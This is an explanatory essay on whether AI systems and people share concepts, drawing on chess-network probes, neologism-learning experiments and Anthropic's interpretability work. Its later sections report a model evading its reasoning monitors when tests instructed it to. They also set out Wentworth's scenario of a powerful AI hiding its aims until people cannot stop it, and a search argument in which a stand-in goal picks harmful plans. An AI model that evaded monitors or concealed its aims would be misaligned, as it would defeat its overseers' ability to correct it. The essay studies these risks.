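Two learners can both pick a starfish as the odd one out, one because it isn't a mammal and the other because it has no fur. But given a fox, a hairless cat and a teddy bear, the first will pick the teddy bear and the second will pick the hairless cat. Similarity scores average over many cases, so a difference that affects only a few may barely change them.

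Mahner and colleagues looked for such differences by removing one dimension at a time and checking how much each choice changed. In a sizable share of triplets, people and VGG-16 made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. People relied mostly on what the objects were, and the network more on how they looked. Removing dimensions comes closer to testing Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept, that altering the representation changes what the learner can do. But the researchers removed dimensions from their own summary of the network's choices, not from the network.

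Another test of use is whether a grouping carries over from one task to another. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people compared words for 30 items, judging which of two was closer in meaning to a third. A map of the items based on these judgments predicted 75% of further answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarises the 2023 study's main result as showing that people's concepts had a consistent structure across cultures, while the structure of the language models' concepts depended on the task.

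Those were early models, and later work suggests the opposite. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from context and found that the models' representations converged on a shared, context-independent structure that predicted human judgments.

People's groupings also depend somewhat on the task, as the mug example shows. A fairer test would be whether a model's groupings change when people's do. We could tell a person and a model that foxes and cats catch a certain disease, and ask each whether hairless cats, teddy bears and starfish can catch it too. Someone who had grouped the fox and the cat as mammals would say yes only to the hairless cat.

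## Chess as a test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts

Nearly all the networks in the comparisons with people learned from photographs that people took, labels they chose or text they wrote. AlphaZero learned from none of these, and it never saw a human game. It started with the rules of chess and random network weights, and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Any concept it shares with chess players therefore can't have come from their games or writing.

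AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search uses the network to explore promising moves and replies before choosing a move. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chooses and the results of the games, and does not reward it for playing like a person.

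Any chess concepts that people and AlphaZero share could come from the rules, which people invented, or from the common aim of winning. Similar architecture is a less likely cause, because AlphaZero's convolutional network has little in common with a brain. But neither can calculate the whole game, so both have to summarise it.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for human concepts. They used concept probes, which are simple formulas that predict the value of a human concept from the numbers inside a network:

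g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer produces for a position. The researchers choose the weights w and the offset b so that g(z) comes close to the concept's true value, c, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For example, c might be a score for how freely a player's pieces can move. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, because a more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself. The researchers then score the probe on 30,000 new positions:

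r² = 1 − [sum of (c − g)²] / [sum of (c − average c)²]

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the true values for three positions are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 2, it scores 0.5.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions with formulas people wrote. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves. They trained a separate probe for every concept at each layer and at many stages of training.

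The board already contains all the information about a position, so a network can only make that information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran their probes on the raw board and on the untrained network. For many concepts, both scores were low, which means training had made those concepts easier to extract.

Many concepts became much easier to extract after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From step 64,000 onward, probes at the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Other probes did well at detecting whether a player could capture the opponent's queen or was in danger of checkmate on the next move.

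The probes did worst on concepts involving pawns, and they scored close to zero on a few concepts at every layer. The method may partly explain this, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and each probe can use only a few numbers. Probes also predicted Stockfish's overall score for threats less well than they detected particular threats. That score depends on how much weight Stockfish gives each threat, and AlphaZero may weight threats differently.

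Some of the probe's errors revealed a real difference between the two programs. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish, an exchange of queens was half finished and White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore the pending capture because its search will finish the exchange, but AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to look slightly ahead.

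*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version, also tests which human concepts predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result.

| Training steps | Concepts that help predict AlphaZero's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space |
| After 8,000 | Also king safety, threats and mobility, but only slightly |
| 32,000 and later | King safety, threats and mobility much more than before |

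After 128,000 training steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books for beginners, where a queen is worth nine pawns. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps understood material much better than the one at 16,000, and that the next version's main advantage was its understanding of king safety.

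AlphaZero's choice of opening moves developed differently from people's. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted more first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely, then narrowed them down. Its choices also varied between training runs. At one point in a well-known opening, two of four runs gave Black's knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly favored a pawn move. Many experts consider these moves equally good. Human chess concepts, however, emerged in much the same way in the two runs that the researchers probed. This fits the looser version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the world limits the useful options but leaves some choice between them.

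### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract a concept from the network's internal numbers, but the formula may be tracking something that accompanies the concept instead. A probe for king safety, for instance, might rely mostly on whether the king has castled. Testing the probe on new positions wouldn't reveal this if castled kings were usually safer there too.

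A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, which is Freiesleben's second condition for representing it. To test this, researchers could alter the numbers that the probe relies on and see whether AlphaZero's play changes. McGrath and colleagues warn that altering them might put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, which would make the result hard to interpret.

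A successful probe, like a high brain score, doesn't show that the network divides up information as people do. AlphaZero may contain all the information in *king safety* without representing it as a single concept.

Researchers can also probe only for concepts they have thought of. McGrath and colleagues therefore split the network's activity into patterns without reference to human concepts, but most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

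### Do human concepts fade in later layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a different program in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. It is a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. It provides less clear evidence than AlphaZero because it learned from human game positions scored by Stockfish. The six concepts they tested included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a pawn protects a knight.

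In the early layers, their most accurate type of probe was right about 80–85% of the time for most of the concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. By the fifteenth of 18 layers, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%. The researchers conclude that the program's thinking becomes less human-like as it gets better at chess.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because they compared the layers of one finished network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. McGrath and colleagues did follow a network as it improved, and found that most human concepts became easier to extract. Some, such as material and threats, later became harder to extract from AlphaZero's last layers, but many remained about as easy to extract there as in the middle layers, and mate threats became easier.

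A concept can also fade in later layers because the network has already used it. For example, a network may not retain *knight outpost* after using it to choose a move. The high scores in early layers are hard to interpret too, since Lomasov and colleagues don't report scores for the raw board or an untrained network. An outpost depends only on where a few pieces stand, so a probe might detect many outposts from the raw board alone.

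They also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% on knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% on control of the centre. The paper describes the overall drop as 10–20%, but none of the drops it reports is larger than 12 percentage points. The researchers infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, the probes, too, were trained only on ordinary chess positions, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network.

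### Finding concepts that human games lack

A list of human concepts won't reveal any concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such concepts without a list in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of a study first posted in 2023.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, enough to score about 61% against the other, so the disagreements probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, the search supplied a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and others that it rejected. The researchers then looked for a vector v, a list of weights on the network's internal numbers, that solves this problem:

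minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small leaves most of the weights at zero. Setting every weight to zero also meets the condition, so that solution has to be excluded. The resulting v measures something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of at every step. If the plan were to trap a rook, for example, v might measure how few squares the rook could reach. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

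Each vector was a candidate concept. To find more examples of it, the researchers looked for other positions where the same vector separated preferred lines from rejected ones.

Next they checked whether another network could learn the candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of a concept's examples, students did as well on that concept as versions of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps.

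This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the requirement that the student not already know the concept, so it doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns of internal numbers from each. They then tried to reconstruct the candidate vector from each set of patterns, using the same number from both, and calculated

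novelty = error with human-game patterns − error with AlphaZero-game patterns

They kept a candidate only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used. That removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the originals.

A concept is therefore "novel" only in the sense that AlphaZero's games account for it better than human games do, as measured inside AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might understand an idea well even if it rarely appears in human games.

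### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three stages. First they tried to find the best move in each position. Then they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

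| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.

One concept involved quiet moves that prepare a surprising sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then moved the bishop to that square. In one continuation, the weakness allowed White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual piece values is 9 points for 6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

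The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people judge which concepts matter in a position by habit, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. People also play against opponents who get tired and run short of time, so their best practical move may differ from AlphaZero's.

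All four grandmasters improved, but this is weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because by the usual formula it would be at least about 0.32 for eight gains, two losses and three unchanged scores that average 0.85. With an error of 0.32, the gain would probably still be significant, but much less clearly. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

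The study also had no control group for the grandmasters. The student networks could be compared with networks trained on random positions, but all four grandmasters studied examples of the concepts they were tested on. They may have learned something more general, such as to look for quiet moves that break the usual rules. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced already look for such moves. Another group could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then take the same test. If that group improved as much as the grandmasters did, the particular concepts would have made no difference.

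The 13 concepts were a selected sample, so success on eight of them doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network and draw on few of its internal numbers. The filters then kept those that a student network could learn from examples. This process might have excluded a concept made up of thousands of slight clues. The student networks also had the same architecture as AlphaZero, so the filters might have kept concepts that are easy for such a network to learn but difficult for a person.

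### From chess to other subjects

AlphaZero provides the best evidence so far that a machine can develop human concepts on its own, without human data. Its concepts of material and king safety must have come from the game and from trying to win it. The evidence that it also developed concepts people lack is weaker, because it rests on a comparison of games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's representations of positions from its own games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues treat the difference as a rough indication of extra concepts, but it might also reflect unusual combinations of familiar ones.

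How hard these concepts are to learn seems to depend heavily on what the learner already knows. The grandmasters had only four worked examples per concept, which could be enough only for someone already considering few possibilities. In terms of teaching dimension, a beginner would need many more examples, or years of ordinary lessons first. Even the grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move about half the time, though they might have done better with more time or a chance to play out their own ideas against it. Finding the examples also took a lot of resources and required full access to AlphaZero's network and search.

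Whatever the grandmasters learned, they learned from moves alone, without new words or explanations. This was useful because the researchers couldn't explain the concepts well. For example, they say it isn't obvious what the puzzles for the sacrifice concept have in common. But a grandmaster taught only through moves could come to choose AlphaZero's moves more often and still have a different concept, much as the number player and the grid player choose the same moves for different reasons.

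Chess makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. The pieces, the legal moves and the definition of winning are the same for people and AlphaZero. In medicine or politics, a machine might divide a situation into different parts than a person would, and it might be trained to produce different outcomes from the ones the person wants. Chess players also have good reason to trust AlphaZero's strange moves, because it wins. A doctor who learned a machine's concept of a high-risk patient might have to wait years to find out whether it was any good.

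## New words for concepts that only one side has

Once a chess idea has a name, such as *fork* for a move that attacks two pieces at once, players can discuss it without a board. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no names for whatever they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines will need many neologisms, new words for concepts that the existing vocabulary doesn't capture. *Doomscrolling* is a recent example in English.

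New words could help people and machines learn each other's concepts. Some would give people a name for a machine's concept. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. A general idea may have been behind the move, but nobody has identified it. Other new words would teach a human concept to a machine. For instance, a model's concept of *high-quality code* may not match a programmer's.

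Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim base their argument on the premise that people and machines have different concepts, which they don't try to prove. They expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. This expectation fits the evidence on typicality, where language models matched people poorly. It fits less well with the evidence on broad categories, which models learn easily.

### What makes a new word useful

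A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. We would almost never use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and we use *thing* constantly but it conveys little. Descriptions of AI systems can also be too specific or too general. A full list of a network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone, and a test score is too coarse to predict much about what the network will do elsewhere.

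The learner must also be able to grasp the concept. This condition comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not yet alone. A good word also combines with others, as *house* does in *houseboat* and *courthouse*.

A new word can also discourage researchers from assuming they have found a human concept. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a unit in a network whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept *sentiment*ₘ, with m for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. This caution is sensible because some cages scored high on VGG-16's *animal* dimension. But people could use the label for years and understand the concept no better than they understand Cappelen and Dever's *gloobish*.

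### Would a long phrase do as well?

People often learn new things without new words, by combining old words into longer descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying *house*. That is a good reason to give short names to concepts that come up often. But if a long description can convey a concept at all, people *can* understand it in their existing vocabulary, and the paper's title is too strong.

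Existing words can convey a lot. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver works out from a few examples how to transform a grid of coloured squares. One participant saw the examples and wrote instructions, and another received only the instructions and a new grid. For 354 of the puzzles (88%), at least one set of instructions enabled another person to produce the right answer. The successful instructions used only about 640 different words, not counting colours, numbers and pronouns.

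People who followed the instructions, however, got the right answer only about half the time. The writers used about as many phrases to say which ideas were relevant and how to check the result as they did to describe the procedure itself. Both the writers and the followers were people, and the puzzles were designed around concepts that people share, such as objects and their positions. The experiment shows that old words can express new combinations of familiar concepts, but a machine's concept might not be such a combination.

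Larger vision networks matched people's judgments hardly any better than smaller ones, so the evidence doesn't support the expectation that models' concepts will automatically converge with ours as they improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue against convergence, saying that adversarial images will probably continue to fool networks but not people, and that systems that outperform people will widen the gap. But better performance doesn't necessarily widen the gap, because a system can outperform people by calculating further with familiar concepts, as Stockfish 8 did with formulas that people wrote.

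### Training a single word

A language model converts each word in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, the word's embedding, before doing anything else with it. Neologism learning creates one new embedding and leaves the rest of the model alone. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, give the fullest test of the method, which works as follows:

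1. Freeze all the model's weights, including the embeddings of existing words.
2. Add a new word, and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word.
3. Collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and an ordinary answer that doesn't.
4. Adjust only the new embedding, until the model tends to give answers that show the concept.
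5. Ask the model to describe the new word in English.
6. Put the description in place of the new word and check whether the model behaves the same way. The researchers call this plug-in evaluation.

In its simplest form, step 4 looks for the embedding E that minimises the average of

−log p(y | x, E)

Here x is a question containing the new word, y is an answer that shows the concept, and p is the probability the model gives that answer. The researchers got better results from a longer formula that also makes the ordinary answer less likely relative to y.

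Anyone who doesn't use the new word gets exactly the original model. Because the weights are frozen, the word can only trigger behaviour the model could already produce.

The researchers taught seven concepts to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. For each concept they used 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions, and they tested the word on 100 other questions. They scored it by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training answers:

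(score with the word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for *single sentence* averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average to about two sentences. The table also shows the plug-in results for a long description and for one-word synonyms.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
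|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of *like* | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words on average, which supports the objection that a long phrase may work in place of a new word. But people already have words for all seven concepts, so the experiment couldn't show whether existing words are enough for a concept that only a machine has.

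Another experiment came closer to such a concept. The researchers taught Gemma a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than it would to a reference answer. No person could judge this by eye. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples. At the same time, it learned words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. When a request combined all three concepts, Gemma scored 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples, but for two of the three pairs, examples worked about as well. The experiment also taught one model's preferences to another, without any person learning the concept.

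Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim made a small attempt in the other direction. They had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a word, *good*ₘ, on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not *good*ₘ", Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest, so the word had captured something about its preferences. The effect was modest, though, with "extremely *good*ₘ" answers averaging 3.8 and "extremely not *good*ₘ" ones 3.2.

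### Asking for a *lack* answer

In an early test, the researchers trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One suggestion, *lack*, shortened Gemma's answers even though it had looked like a mistake. When the researchers prompted Gemma with "give me a lack answer", its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers.

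The word *lack* also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call *lack* a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity, though people don't use it that way. Both are Google models, so similar training could explain the shared effect. It would also help to know how much other odd requests, such as "give me a table answer", shorten the replies.

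Some of the other synonyms may reflect the method more than the concept. The word for frequent use of *like* started with the embedding of *single*, and Gemma's synonyms for it were *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated* and *single*. The word for short answers started with the embedding of *accurate*, and its synonyms included *exact*, *precise* and *accurate*. In these cases, Gemma seems to have described the starting embedding rather than what the word had come to mean. Gemma also gave *detailed* as a synonym for the long-answer word, which makes sense to people, but asking for a detailed answer made its replies slightly shorter.

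The long descriptions were partly Gemini's work. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the answers into a single instruction. For *like*, the researchers suspect that Gemini's instruction just reflects how often Gemma used the word. Such an instruction would still be useful to a person, but it would be Gemini's observation about Gemma's output rather than Gemma's own account of the concept.

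A description can also pass the plug-in test and still describe a different concept. The description for wrong answers, which was to reply with a random word or a string of characters, closed 127% of the gap when given to Gemma. But a score for wrongness can't distinguish giving the wrong year for a battle from typing random letters. Even a better score would leave some of the uncertainty that Quine found in all translation. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, by Hewitt, adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

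### The same name on both sides

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give a formal condition under which a person and a machine can communicate in named concepts. The condition is that each name stands for the same thing, or something similar enough, on both sides. We can check this by imagining that the person has a knob for each of her concepts. She turns the *size* knob, watches which of the machine's numbers changes, and names that number *size*.

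Suppose H is the person's concept and Z is the machine's concept with the same name. The condition is that

Z = μ(H, N)

where N is random noise and μ is a rule for converting one into the other. It has two parts:

- **No mixing.** While H stays the same, changes to anything else must not affect Z.
- **One direction.** As H increases, the average value of Z must always rise or always fall.

If H is a gear's temperature in Celsius, its temperature in Fahrenheit meets both conditions. The sum of the gear's temperature and its speed fails the first, because it changes when the gear speeds up even if its temperature stays the same. A number that rises until 20 degrees and then falls fails the second, because it could have the same value at 15 degrees and at 25. Requiring both conditions is deliberately cautious, so communication may sometimes succeed when they aren't both met.

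In one example, researchers train a network to report the shape and size of a white object on a black background, using correct labels for both. The object is in the centre of every picture. They then move it around and train a second program to tell whether it is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner, using only the network's numbers for *shape* and *size*. The program does better than guessing, which it could not do unless those numbers also contained information about position.

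A test on centred pictures wouldn't reveal this, because position never changes in them. A person who read that a decision depended only on shape and size would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that position didn't matter. Marconato and colleagues call this problem concept leakage, and it can occur even when every training example is labelled correctly.

The *lack* answers seem to fail the no-mixing condition too. When Hewitt asked Gemma for a single sentence, the reply didn't have the same terse tone as a *lack* answer. If *lack* controls both length and tone, neither *short* nor *blunt* is the right name for it, and a new word would be safer. The condition is harder to check for concepts like this than for pictures. A researcher can move a shape without changing its size, but can't easily make a paragraph more sincere without changing anything else about it.

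### How much a model can put into words

A model can describe a concept only if the relevant part of its internal state affects what it writes about the concept. At Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how large that part is, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction in its internal numbers that makes the model more likely to write that word, either next or later on. They did this by calculating how a small change in the numbers h at layer ℓ affects the numbers at the final layer:

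J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it picks out what generally prepares the model to write a word, rather than what happens to produce that word in one sentence. If we apply J_ℓ to the model's current state and then use the model's own step for converting numbers to words, we get a ranked list of the words it is prepared to write.

For example, when Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", *spider* ranks high in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the *spider* direction with the *ant* direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

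In the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. The researchers also split Claude's representations of individual concepts into a part built from word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation.

But this small part largely determines what Claude reports. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced this part with the corresponding part for a different sport, that sport became one of Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder had the same effect in only 5%.

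Claude also uses information without going through the word part. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced the *Spanish* direction with the *French* one. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. People can similarly follow grammar rules they can't state.

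The 10% is a share of the variation in Claude's internal numbers, not of its concepts, so it doesn't imply that 90% of Claude's concepts have no words. One concept can be partly in the 10% and partly in the other 90%, as *Spanish* is. Much of that 90% seems to be routine information about things like syntax.

The method also can't count the concepts that would need a new word, because it finds only directions that match existing vocabulary. Even *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as two separate words. A concept with no name might show up weakly across many words or not at all. The researchers couldn't make sense of some of the lists, which might be noise or might reflect concepts that people lack. They tested Claude's reasoning on problems whose hidden steps have obvious names, such as *spider* and *China*, so the results don't show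 that Claude reasons only in concepts that people can name.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

When the researchers suppressed the strongest word directions, Claude did much worse on problems that it had to solve in several steps without writing them down. Its results on school mathematics problems declined much less when it could write the steps down. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to see which concepts a model is using. But people see only the steps the model writes down, and a familiar word may have an unfamiliar meaning.

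In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Concept mismatch need not be the cause, because a model can share all its reader's concepts and still leave out steps or conceal them. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors mainly in tests that instructed it to, and saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. Future models could also do more of their reasoning before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts fear this will happen if other companies copy and extend Astra's looped design, which reuses the same layers several times.

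Plug-in evaluation might help show whether an odd phrase in a model's reasoning has meaning. If a model keeps writing "disclaim marinade", researchers could replace the phrase with a guess in plain English and check whether the model still reaches the same answers. They should also try deleting the phrase. If that makes no difference, it is probably noise.

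## What a mismatch would mean for directing AI systems

When a model uses a phrase in a way people can't interpret, they lose some insight into what the model is doing. It could be worse if a system has no simple counterpart for a concept people use to direct it, such as *safe*, *honest* or *human*, because the system may then connect instructions that use the word to something else.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that most human concepts have counterparts in AI systems. His essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's concepts are alien. Wentworth thinks several technical ways of directing a powerful AI might work if most human concepts translate well, but he considers 99% an entirely reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe if they don't. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20%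 chance of being basically right about AI concepts.

### Wentworth's argument

His argument for the bad case goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and are far more powerful than people. We will then have almost no bargaining power, so our future will depend on what the systems aim for.
2. Human concepts have no faithful translation into these systems' ontologies.
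3. Any goal or instruction is therefore tied to a stand-in, which matches the human concept only in some cases. A system that valued humans, for example, would value its own version of *human*, and might replace us with something that fitted this version and used fewer resources.
4. The systems' concepts don't become more human as their abilities grow.
5. Eventually a system searches hard enough to reach cases where the stand-in and the human concept differ, and acts on the stand-in.

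Wentworth adds that a capable system could foresee this conflict, which would give it a reason to hide its aims until people could no longer stop it.

He admits that the second premise is oversimplified. In the bad case, he expects a translation to exist but to be very long in the system's internal language, so people would need great precision to instil it. The fourth premise has some support, since larger vision networks matched people's judgments hardly any better than smaller ones. This is evidence that the gap persists, but it doesn't show that the gap widens.

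Even a short translation might not be enough. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky doubted that current training methods can reliably direct an AI as its builders intend, and suspected that this accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect this kind of training to work either, and that he mostly hopes other methods will. So even in his view, shared concepts make the problem solvable, but builders would still need a method that works.

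### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

One commenter questioned why it would matter if an AI's concepts were unlike ours, since a system that deals with people has to understand them and so could work out what they mean. Wentworth replied by imagining an AI that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields, the basic ingredients of modern particle physics. The simulation includes people, so the AI can predict every word they say. But it never uses the concept *person* or *company*, just as a simulation of every molecule in a gas needn't use *temperature*. To give this AI a goal about a company, someone would have to define the company in terms of fields.

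The commenter suggested asking the AI to improve a company in a way people would accept after long deliberation. The commenter argued that the AI should be able to do this because it could predict whether people would call something a company. Wentworth replied that the AI would represent this goal using its own concepts too. Its concepts of a *company* and of *accepting* a change might therefore differ greatly from what people meant in unfamiliar situations.

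Another participant thought the trouble would start when no real person was there to judge. During training, the AI can predict what an actual person will say. Later, "what the person would accept" has to refer to something in the AI's model, but training has settled what it refers to only for cases where the person was present. Ebenezer Dukakis, a third participant, objected that an AI trained to predict text would have had a lot of practice at inferring people's opinions from its simulation. He seems right that it could predict those opinions, but it might still aim for something else.

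Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate and didn't expect a strong AI to work like this. The example shows only that a system could predict people without using their concepts.

### One misjudged plan in a thousand

Rare errors in a stand-in can matter a lot when a system searches for the plan with the highest score. Suppose the stand-in scores 1 plan in 1,000 wrongly, giving a bad plan the score of a good one. Someone who checked 100 plans at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no errors. But a search through 1,000,000 plans would include about 1,000 of these bad plans. If even one of them outscores every good plan, the system will choose a bad plan.

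This result depends on the assumption that some misjudged plans outscore every good one. If the misjudged plans had the same spread of scores as the others, one of them would rank first in only about 1 in 1,000 searches. If they all scored poorly, none would ever rank first.

For a case in between, suppose that 1 misjudged plan in 100 scores higher than any good plan can, and the others score too low to win. Each plan then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of these traps. The probability that a search of n plans ends in a trap is

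1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

| Plans searched | Chance that the chosen plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

The same stand-in is quite safe in a weak system and almost certain to fail in a strong one, so tests on the weak system could be badly misleading.

Adversarial images make the assumption fairly plausible. Ordinary photographs rarely fool a good image classifier that badly, but someone who searches for pictures that do can find them easily. Instead of taking the top plan, the system could pick at random from the best 10,000 of a million plans. It would then choose one of the ten or so traps only about once in 1,000 tries, but its plan would usually be slightly worse than the top one.

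### Is the diamond still there?

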